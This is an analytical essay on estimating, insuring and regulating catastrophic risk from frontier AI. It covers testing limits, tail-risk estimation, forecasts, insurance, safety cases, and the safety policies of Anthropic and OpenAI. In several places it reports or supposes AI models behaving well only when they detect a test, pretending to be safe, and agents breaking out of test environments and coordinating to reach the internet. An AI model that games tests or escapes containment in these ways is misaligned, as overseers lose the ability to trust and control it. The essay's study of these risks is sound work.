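Developers of advanced AI have no equivalent of the white dwarfs, because such systems do not occur in nature. They can also infer little from survival, even without observer selection. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would be consistent with a risk of up to 26% a year, and that bound assumes the systems stayed the same throughout. Developers therefore have to rely on tests, which are easy to repeat, since a developer can put millions of questions to a language model.

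*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in 100 million. A million test prompts would probably not reveal the problem, but 10 billion prompts from users would trigger it about 100 times. A tester who saw no failures in a million prompts could conclude only, by the $3/N$ rule, that those 10 billion prompts would cause fewer than about 30,000 failures.

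Even that limit is valid only if the test prompts are a random sample of what users will ask. Users find new purposes for a system, and some look for ways around its safeguards. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that they often find them soon after a model's release, despite the developer's efforts. The limit also doesn't cover what a model could do under other conditions, because a model that fails at a dangerous task in testing may succeed when someone gives it better tools, clearer instructions or more time.

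The problem is more serious if the model can detect tests, because a model that would cause harm in real use might behave well whenever it detects one. If it detects 99.9% of its tests, only about 1,000 of a million clean results show how it behaves when it classifies a situation as real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate in those situations rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 1,000. If it detects every test, the results set no limit because, as with the survival of the Earth, the evidence would look the same whether the danger was large or small.

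Navaie (2026) goes further in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, suggesting that passing a test may be evidence of deception. That is true only if deceptive models pass more often than honest ones, perhaps because they behave more carefully during tests. If both kinds nearly always pass, a pass is little evidence either way.

### Estimating failures from inside a network

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems from acting against human interests, has proposed a way to estimate the probability of rare failures without finding an example of one. A neural network transforms its input through successive layers. Researchers would describe the range of likely inputs as a probability distribution, calculate approximately how each layer changes it, and use the final distribution to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. This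 could in principle detect a failure too rare to appear in billions of samples.

In the Center's simplest illustration, an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once. If each is active for 1 input in 100, the estimated probability is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. But this calculation assumes that the features are independent. If they were always active together, the true probability would be 1 in 100. The Center describes a similar failure in its layer-by-layer method. If a network calculates the same complicated yes-or-no value twice and compares the results, they will always match, but the method may treat them as separate coin tosses and estimate a 50% chance of a match.

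The Alignment Research Center thinks rough estimates of the chance of a catastrophic action might be enough to distinguish a safe model from one that is only pretending to be safe. The pretending model should occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, so its chance of a catastrophic action should be much higher than the safe model's, even if both are tiny. But the method also needs a second system that can recognise a catastrophic action, which nobody knows how to build reliably. It also needs a realistic distribution of inputs, which is hard to ensure because a deceptive model might act only after a particular event that its testers had not thought of.

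In the Center's early experiments, these methods had not beaten importance sampling, in which testers deliberately use more of the inputs likely to cause failures and then correct for the excess. If they make a dangerous kind of prompt 1,000 times as common as it is in real use, they count each resulting failure as a thousandth of one. In 2025 two of the Center's collaborators, Wu and Hilton, compared importance sampling with extrapolation from a model's internal calculations, using rare outputs from language models. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that importance sampling causes many failures on purpose, which could be dangerous if they are severe.

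Jones and colleagues proposed another method in 2025, which uses scores from ordinary tests instead of the network's internals. Testers score how close each input comes to causing a failure, for instance by the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. They then fit a straight line to the highest scores, on a scale that reflects how rare each score is, and extend it to the much rarer inputs expected after release. This assumes that the scores have an exponential tail. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on user prompts marked as toxic, counting an answer as a failure if it started with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven language models.

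A forecast of this kind comes out too low when the tail is fatter than the line implies, or when real users send a rare kind of prompt that the tests lacked. A better formula can't help if scores on common prompts reveal little about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models to have more predictable tails. This cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to guard a password, and by a factor of 14 for a simulated agent avoiding traps. On the toxic prompts, the median improvement for one small model was a factor of 3.3. The training can correct a tail only for the kinds of input that developers have collected, and a model that behaved differently when it recognised a test would still produce misleading scores.

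### Evidence about worst cases

Navaie argues that research on AI alignment, which tries to keep capable systems acting in line with human values, has borrowed the wrong habits from the rest of AI research. Most researchers report average performance, but a safety claim depends on the failures, so when a system succeeds in 99.9% of tests, the remaining 0.1% matter most. He recommends requiring stronger evidence when the possible harm is more severe and less reversible. He does not propose aviation's one-in-a-billion target for AI, because AI has neither the accident statistics nor the well-defined types of failure needed to make such a number meaningful. He also accepts that no finite set of tests could show that a general-purpose system is safe in every use.

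Navaie proposes a code for reporting research, which would make safety claims easier to check but would not certify any system as safe. The claims could then go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Four reported results for worst cases or deliberate attacks, and none of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim. He coded the papers alone, and because the sample was so small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

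The lack of outside checks matters because, under the flawed-argument formula, most of the risk can come from the chance that the safety argument is wrong. Suppose a developer argues that its model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 2,000. Further tests of the same kind might lower the developer's one-in-a-million estimate, but would leave the overall risk almost unchanged. If outside experts examined the argument closely enough to cut the chance of a flaw to 1%, the overall risk would fall to about 1 in 10,000.

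## Estimating and insuring losses from frontier AI

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has no record of catastrophes from which to estimate a tail exponent. Researchers have instead used invented scenarios, forecasts, mathematical models of sudden failure and records of smaller incidents. These methods are useful for a fat-tailed risk only to the extent that they cover the largest losses, and most cover only much smaller ones.

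### Pricing imagined catastrophes

American insurers already have some practice at pricing disasters that have never happened. In one exercise, a federal terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb in Atlanta spread radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes running many such exercises for AI, with one group inventing the disasters and another pricing them.

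A round begins when an agency (which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer) writes a detailed story of one catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a cheap nerve agent, makes five vials of it in a laboratory and releases it in twenty New York subway cars. The story should show what caused each step and what could have prevented it. Underwriters then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines their figures with estimates from real events, publishes the result and commissions the next story.

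To combine the figures, Carpenter and colleagues use a jump process, in which losses drift slowly most of the time and a catastrophe occasionally causes a sudden large one. If catastrophes of some type arrive at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year and cost $\xi$ on average, then

$$\text{expected loss per year} = \lambda\,\xi$$

Suppose the underwriters expect the subway attack once in 500 years and put its cost at $20 billion. The attack then adds $40 million a year to the expected loss, whereas an analyst who relied on past events would add nothing. If an analyst informally accounts for a fraction $\pi$ of the imagined losses, a case Carpenter and colleagues allow for, the estimate is too low by $(1-\pi)\lambda\xi$, which is $30 million a year when $\pi$ is a quarter. Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to help most in its early rounds, before other people have learned about the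 same dangers.

The method covers only the part of the tail that somebody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about the risks that remain. They also assume that the underwriters' errors cancel out, though no AI catastrophe has occurred to check this against. If all the underwriters judge AI by the disasters they already know, consulting more of them won't correct the error they share.

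Carpenter and colleagues say that their framework can handle catastrophes with extremely large losses, but they assume that the average loss is finite and that the losses have a moment generating function. If that function is finite for positive values, as the usual method of deriving averages from it requires, the losses cannot have a fat tail under Weitzman's definition. An agency could partly avoid this problem by asking underwriters for the probability that losses will exceed each of several amounts, instead of one average cost for each scenario.

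### Forecasts for several sizes of loss

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced a dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the chances of various disasters (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). According to Harford (*The problem with P(doom)*, 2026), the thresholds range from the loss of £1 billion or 1,000 lives to the loss of 10% of the world's population.

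Forecasts at two thresholds imply a tail exponent. If the chance of a loss above $x_1$ is $p_1$ and the chance of a loss above a larger figure $x_2$ is $p_2$, then a power law through both points has

$$a = \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{\ln(x_2/x_1)}$$

For example, a 10% chance of at least 1,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of at least 1 million would imply an exponent of 0.67, low enough for the average death toll to depend on the size of the world's population. This approach covers the tail, and Harford adds that people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones. But predicting small losses well is little evidence that a forecaster can predict large ones if the two have different causes. People can learn almost nothing about engineered pandemics from lawsuits over bad advice from chatbots.

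Forecasts of AI catastrophe are hard to compare unless they use the same size of loss. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, around 800 million people, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* describes an MIT study in which 272 other experts gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks alone. That is 70 times the Institute's figure for 2030, but an insurer could accept both estimates because the MIT study counted any event with more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

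### Failure past a threshold

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive the tail of the loss distribution from how an AI system might fail. In this model, some quantity $\alpha$, such as the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system's safeguards, varies at random. Below a critical value $\alpha_c$, the system returns to a safe state after small disturbances, and the loss $Y$ is zero. Above that value, the safe state disappears, and the system jumps to a distant state that causes a large loss.

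A loss is impossible unless $\alpha$ passes the threshold, so for any positive loss $y$

$$P(Y > y) \le P(\alpha \ge \alpha_c)$$

A developer who could show that a crossing was very unlikely would therefore also have shown that catastrophe was very unlikely. Perrier goes further and claims that for very large losses, the probability of a crossing and the probability of catastrophe become practically equal. That would be true only if every crossing caused an unlimited loss. In Perrier's main example, the loss grows with the distance past the threshold, so a larger loss requires a rarer value of $\alpha$.

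The same example shows where the fat tail comes from. If the loss is proportional to the $k$th power of the distance past the threshold, and that distance has a Pareto tail with exponent $b$, the loss has a tail exponent of $b/k$. With $k = 2$, the average loss is finite if $b$ is 4 and infinite if $b$ is 2. To tell which case applies, an analyst would have to know how $\alpha$ behaves at values nobody has observed. Perrier does not specify what $\alpha$ would be in a real system.

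### Risk as expected harm

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose software that would monitor an AI system throughout its working life. They define AI risk, $R$, as the expected value of the harm the system causes. The software would estimate this risk continually, because the possible harms and their probabilities can change when people use the same model for something new. This is an advantage over a single test before release.

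But $R$, like any expected value, can be the same for a steady run of small losses and a rare catastrophe. If one AI system makes 10,000 errors a year that cost $1,000 each, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, $R$ is $10 million a year for both.

Banerjee and Raju also state that their software would never observe $R$, the harm or the probabilities directly. It would predict how the AI system should behave, detect deviations and attribute them to the system's data, hardware or model. A year of monitoring would provide thousands of chances to learn from the system that makes small errors, but the dangerous system might behave exactly as predicted until the year of the catastrophe. Banerjee and Raju prove that their method can keep risk within a budget under stated assumptions, but a regulator would still need separate evidence that the estimated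 risk includes the tail.

### Shared models and quiet records

Insurers normally reduce risk by covering many customers whose losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 firms each use AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision. Each firm has a 1% chance a year of an accident that costs $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and the actual figure will usually be close to that. Now suppose all the agents rely on the same underlying model, and a flaw in it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident at every firm at once. The expected payment rises by only about $1 million a year, but if the flaw causes those accidents, the insurer owes $1 billion that year. Covering 10,000 firms instead would raise that bill to $10 billion.

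*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) builds a theory of systemic risk around this common shock. The concern is realistic, since *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers giving their own views, conclude that only prevention, such as limiting dependence on any single model, can remove the shared part of the risk. They rule out monitoring because they assume that nobody can intercept an irreversible action once an agent takes it. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave it to others to fit them to real data.

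A shared model also makes past attacks a poor guide to future ones. Ordinary criminals want victims who can pay and police who will lose interest, so they have reason to avoid a target whose failure would disrupt a whole economy. Records of their crimes reflect the damage they wanted to do, which may be far less than they could have done. Suppose thieves cause $1 billion of losses a year, and once in 50 years on average an attacker who does want disruption causes $200 billion. The true average is $5 billion a year, but a ten-year record has an 82% chance of showing only the thefts. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the systemic loss lies in the tail whatever the mix of attackers. They also find that better detection can lead an attacker with a fixed amount of effort to shift it towards the irreversible attacks that detection can't stop.

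### Fewer incidents per use, larger single losses

The best available figures suggest that ordinary AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Trout and colleagues report that a combined index of incidents grew by about 100% a year over that period, while a similar index of usage grew by about 350% a year. The models may have become more reliable, and users may have learned where to trust them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs the lead author, produced the analysis. Trout and colleagues say that the result held in their sensitivity tests, but that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

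The total number of incidents still quadrupled, and single losses seem to be growing. The notable case of 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect that some of the lawsuits over deaths could each settle for millions or tens of millions, and they call these cases signs of thickening tails.

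Larger record losses don't by themselves show that the tail has become fatter. If the number of incidents quadrupled and the tail exponent stayed at 1.1, the largest loss would typically be about 3.5 times as big. Nor could anyone estimate the exponent from a handful of prominent lawsuits selected by news coverage. But an insurer has to pay larger claims whatever their cause. Even if the incident rate fell by 80%, the expected loss per use would stay the same if the average incident became five times as costly.

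In 2026, companies' own AI agents caused a different kind of incident. According to a Bloomberg report carried by insider.gr, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, without the knowledge of the OpenAI researchers running it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI and METR, an independent research group, later described how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

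These break-ins show that such failures happen, but not how often. Outsiders don't know how many comparable tests the companies ran, so the rate could be 1 in 250 (four break-ins in 1,000 tests) or 1 in 250,000 (four in a million). According to a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards it uses in its commercial products, and had given the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured test environment. Break-ins could therefore be much more common in such tests than in ordinary use. However, if researchers can miss a break-in during their own test, the lack of earlier reports is weak evidence that none occurred.

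The break-ins are more informative about how losses combine. If 500 agents each had an independent 1% chance of misbehaving, about five would do so, and the chance of fifty doing so would be negligible. Hundreds acting together is one event whose size grows with the number of agents, so an insurer who treated each agent as a separate risk would badly underestimate the worst case. After these incidents, a developer who argues that a test environment limits the possible damage needs evidence that the environment contains the agents. The damage at Hugging Face doesn't indicate how large the worst loss could be, because it depended on what those agents were trying to do and which systems they could reach.

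### The losses a developer doesn't bear

A developer's loss, like the banks' operational losses, cannot exceed what the company is worth, and limited liability generally protects its shareholders' other assets. If the damage is $L$ and the company is worth $W$, the company's expected loss is the average of $\min(L, W)$.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion a year for society but only $100 million for the developer, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A safeguard that removed the risk for $1 billion a year would save society ten times its cost, but the developer would lose money by paying for it. Fat-tailed damages produce a similar gap. If accidents have a Pareto tail that starts at $1 billion with an exponent of 1.1, the average accident costs $11 billion, of which a company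 worth $100 billion would bear $4.7 billion on average. With an exponent of 1, the average damage is infinite, but the company's average loss is still only $5.6 billion.

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it causes, which leaves it with less reason to prevent that harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers can sometimes correct this incentive by charging riskier companies more, inspecting them and refusing to cover careless ones. But insurance also makes companies less careful, because someone else pays for accidents. It reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this moral hazard. Trout thinks that is most likely for catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, since customers can already punish a company for a faulty product by leaving.

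Compulsory insurance makes a developer consider larger losses only if the policy covers more than the developer could pay itself. Suppose a start-up worth $5 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion accident. Its expected loss is $500,000 a year, because it can lose no more than it is worth. If it had to buy a $50 billion policy, it would instead pay a premium of at least $5 million a year. A trillion-dollar developer could already pay the $50 billion, so the same policy would not increase the losses it has to consider. For that developer, insurance would help only if the insurer was better at preventing accidents, or less overconfident about them, than the developer.

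Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. A pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, would not meet the requirement because the developer would still bear the risk. Nuclear power offers a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American reactor operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, backed by a mutual insurer that charged lower premiums for good results. Serious incidents then declined sharply, according to Trout and colleagues.

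Even a well-designed mutual insurer would not cover the largest losses. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. For comparison, they estimate that the September 11 attacks cost the United States roughly $150 billion and COVID-19 roughly $20 trillion. They look to governments to cover losses above the private limit, but a developer that expects a government rescue has less reason to prevent the disaster. No premium could fully reflect the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

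### Trading growth against extinction

If developers and insurers can't absorb the worst losses, society has to decide how much of the risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI. The economist Charles Jones has modelled this choice. AI makes consumption grow at a rate $g$, but each year of using it carries a chance $\delta$ of human extinction. Society uses AI for $T$ years and then stops, keeping whatever consumption it has reached. If consumption starts at 1 and extinction has a utility of zero, society maximises

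$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(e^{gT}\right)$$

where the first factor is the chance of surviving and $u$ is the utility of the consumption reached. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below $g/\delta$. People become richer as growth continues, so they value their lives more highly in terms of consumption, and at some point they should stop. Relative risk aversion ($\eta$) determines how soon.

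The table assumes growth of 10% a year, an extinction risk of 1% a year, and that a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. The last column replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble in which society either goes extinct or gains unlimited consumption.

| Relative risk aversion | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction | Largest risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
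|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% | Any risk below 100% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% | 7.7% |

Raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 cuts the tolerable chance of extinction from a third to less than a twentieth. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility, so growth remains valuable however rich people become. At 2 or above, utility has an upper limit, and people who already live fairly well can't gain enough to justify a large chance of extinction. Economists usually put risk aversion between about 1.5 and 4, and most of that range is above 2.

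In this model, whether to start using AI doesn't depend on risk aversion. With these figures, society should start only if the yearly risk is below 1.7% (10% divided by six). A regulator who applied the model would therefore need to know whether the real risk is above or below 1.7%, and sceptics say nobody can supply that kind of number.

### The case against the estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 reissue of their earlier essay. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are poor comparisons because they don't show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI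 or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider no better than a guess in this case.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is about political legitimacy as well as accuracy. Governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom, especially if a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall on some groups more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a guess about extinction could justify a ban on releasing AI models openly, for example. They don't object to such forecasts in academic research or private decisions. Some people worried about AI agree that the estimates are weak. Harford quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that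 nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

Other sceptics object that extinction dominates the calculations, a problem Phillips-Robins calls fanaticism. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that an outcome's severity is little evidence of its probability. It recommends the example of the Manhattan Project scientists who, in 1942, considered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it could not. But there the people building the bomb ruled out the catastrophe themselves before testing it, so the example supports placing the burden of proof on developers at least as well as it supports dismissing their critics.

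A Breakthrough Journal essay by long-standing supporters of technological progress agrees that AI poses real dangers but predicts that they will resemble familiar ones, such as criminals and governments misusing a powerful tool. It argues that every high-profile incident involved models in training, in settings designed to test their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report similarly found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The disputed part of the tail depends mainly on future systems, which neither point addresses.

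The essay also criticises a 2025 extinction study by RAND, an American research organisation. According to the essay, RAND ruled out extinction through nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, even though such a war could kill billions. Yet RAND found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The essay's objection is that an AI system able to take over that much industry could also build more warheads.

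The essay describes the study as an attempt to falsify extinction scenarios, which is slightly misleading. In Scientific American, a member of the RAND team explains that they started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a scenario that would prove it wrong. Such a search can show that extinction is possible, but it gives no probability, and the team itself doubted that the usual extinction forecasts were useful for policy. The essay's complaint about nuclear war is still a good one, because an analysis that counts only extinction leaves out every catastrophe with survivors, including some that are probably more likely.

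None of these arguments shows that the risk is zero. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, by a political scientist, accepts that the percentages only express people's confidence, but argues that stakes this large deserve attention even at minuscule odds. The Ninth Circuit rejected similar reasoning in the fuel economy case, where an agency used zero because estimates varied widely. Someone who gives the expert panel's estimate of 2% by 2050 a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and otherwise sees no risk, should use 0.2%, not zero.

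Some policies would be worth adopting despite those doubts, and others would not. The panel's 2% works out at about 1 in 1,200 a year. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a safeguard would halve its probability. At a tenth of the panel's figure, the safeguard would still prevent about $4 billion of expected losses a year, so it would be worth adopting if it cost $1 billion. An equally effective restriction that cost $100 billion a year would not be worth adopting even at the panel's full figure, unless the catastrophe would cost more than about $240 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification has the most force against such a restriction, because its supporters would have to defend a higher probability or a larger loss.

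## What frontier AI developers and governments must show

Companies and legislators have had to write rules for frontier AI without an agreed estimate of how much harm it might do, so most of their rules depend on whether a model has a particular dangerous capability, which is easier to test. AI companies adopted the first such rules voluntarily. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies. A typical policy names a capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and specifies the safeguards the company must have once a model reaches it.

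### The rule-out standard

Tests of a model are often inconclusive, so these policies need a rule for doubtful cases. Under a rule-out standard, a company adds safeguards unless it can show that the model lacks the dangerous capability, so it also adds them when tests are inconclusive. A company could instead wait to add safeguards until it has proved that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic applied this standard to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could substantially help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Although it had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, it released the model with a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. These were to include software that screens prompts and answers as they appear, and a rapid response when someone finds a way around the safeguards,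 according to plans on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026). A false alarm would have caused fairly little disruption, because most customers could still use the model much as before.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its policy. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

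Before OpenAI knew whether its Astra model had the capabilities that worried the company, it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring Astra for risky actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face break-in as a second reason for its caution that summer. The company stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as aiming to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

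OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. In one test, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI also announced that its safeguards were good enough for release, but that only a small group of testers would initially get the most advanced cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying that it could not rule out the danger.

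The rule-out standard had settled only that Astra needed stronger safeguards. The test for whether those safeguards were strong enough was vaguer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a dangerous model before release and, at the Critical level, during development too. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are needed, and the company decides when the risk is low enough.

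Published refusal rates take judgement to interpret, because they can't establish on their own that the risk is small. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made twenty would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. This is not the chance of an actual attack, because OpenAI has other safeguards to catch what the model doesn't refuse.

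OpenAI also gave agents extremely hard or impossible tasks and let them try to break into the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. The improvement is encouraging, but an agent that recognised the test as a trap would also not have tried.

### From fixed thresholds to published reports

The rule-out standard gets harder to apply as models improve. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The case had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them.

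On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy.

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy drops Anthropic's commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The policy also no longer requires the affirmative case. Some demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry, as is a "strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, and it promised to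 keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds.

In place of the dropped commitments, the company publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. In each report, the company assesses the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to proceed.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also thought the old thresholds discouraged companies from declaring a model dangerous, because they would then have to pause.

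If each company has to show only how much risk its own model adds, no company is held responsible for the risk they create together. Suppose ten companies offer models that could each help the same terrorists, and the chance of an attack is 2% a year. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorists can use another, and the chance stays at about 2%. Each company can then truthfully report that its own model adds almost nothing to the risk, even though the ten could remove the risk if they all withdrew their models.

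The new policy does not fill that gap. Anthropic could publish a Risk Report concluding that the danger is unacceptably high and still release the model, and the policy doesn't require anyone else to show that the risk is contained. In this respect it resembles American environmental review, which requires an agency to study a danger but then lets the agency proceed. Williams and Freund add that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out of the published reports. The policy required outside review only in narrow circumstances, but in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

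Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably. The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same capabilities. They doubted that the company would ever have paused, and thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. That is a good reason to prefer the new policy to an insincere version of the old one, but it is also evidence that a voluntary burden of proof is likely to fail when meeting it would mean falling behind competitors.

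### Safety cases

Other hazardous industries put the required argument and its evidence into a safety case. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and its offshore oil and gas installations also need them. The operator must make the argument, and a regulator can question each step. Engineers can choose their own methods, as long as they can justify the result.

Researchers have sketched several kinds of safety case for AI. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model can't do the dangerous thing at all, which is what the developer must show under a rule-out standard. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be capable of harm but claims that the safeguards would prevent it. Once OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, any safety case for the model had to rely on its safeguards and on evidence about its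 behaviour.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have adapted safety cases, mainly because most of them start too late. A developer builds a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers have to do more than test. They must also justify their decisions throughout design and construction, and keep checking the aircraft until it leaves service.

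A full safety case for an AI model would begin before training. To argue that a model won't help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the developer would explain what it did about dangerous material in the training data, how later training changed the model's behaviour, and what guardrails would catch requests that got past those measures. Feakins and colleagues would have the developer record the danger remaining after each step, so that a critic could see which part the argument depended on most.

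They also found gaps in the reasoning of existing example safety cases. One sketch supported the claim that a model posed no risk of new cyberattacks directly with test results, without an argument connecting the two. That argument is often the hard part, because it has to explain why a model that fails at a task in testing would also fail at it in the world. A safety case without it can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that exists to approve a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that writing safety cases harms developers' thinking, and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to gather and organise evidence about risk during development.

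Their treatment of catastrophe is less convincing. They note that if a release had even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity would seem to be infinite, and multiplying probability by severity would no longer work. They propose applying the British principle that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a developer to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

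That principle still works only if the loss is finite. Suppose a regulator treats a cost more than ten times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, and a safeguard would lower the yearly chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 1 in a million. The safeguard's expected benefit is $100 million a year, so the developer must install it unless it costs more than $1 billion a year. If the loss is infinite, no cost is disproportionate, and the developer can never stop adding safeguards. The developer and the regulator are therefore left with the same dispute about the worst case that Weitzman and Nordhaus had.

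Someone also has to accept the remaining risk. In the approach Feakins and colleagues describe, this is the "risk owner", who for an AI model would usually be the developer. That works reasonably well when the owner would bear most of the loss. When the damage would exceed the company's worth and fall mostly on other people, a regulator has a stronger claim to decide.

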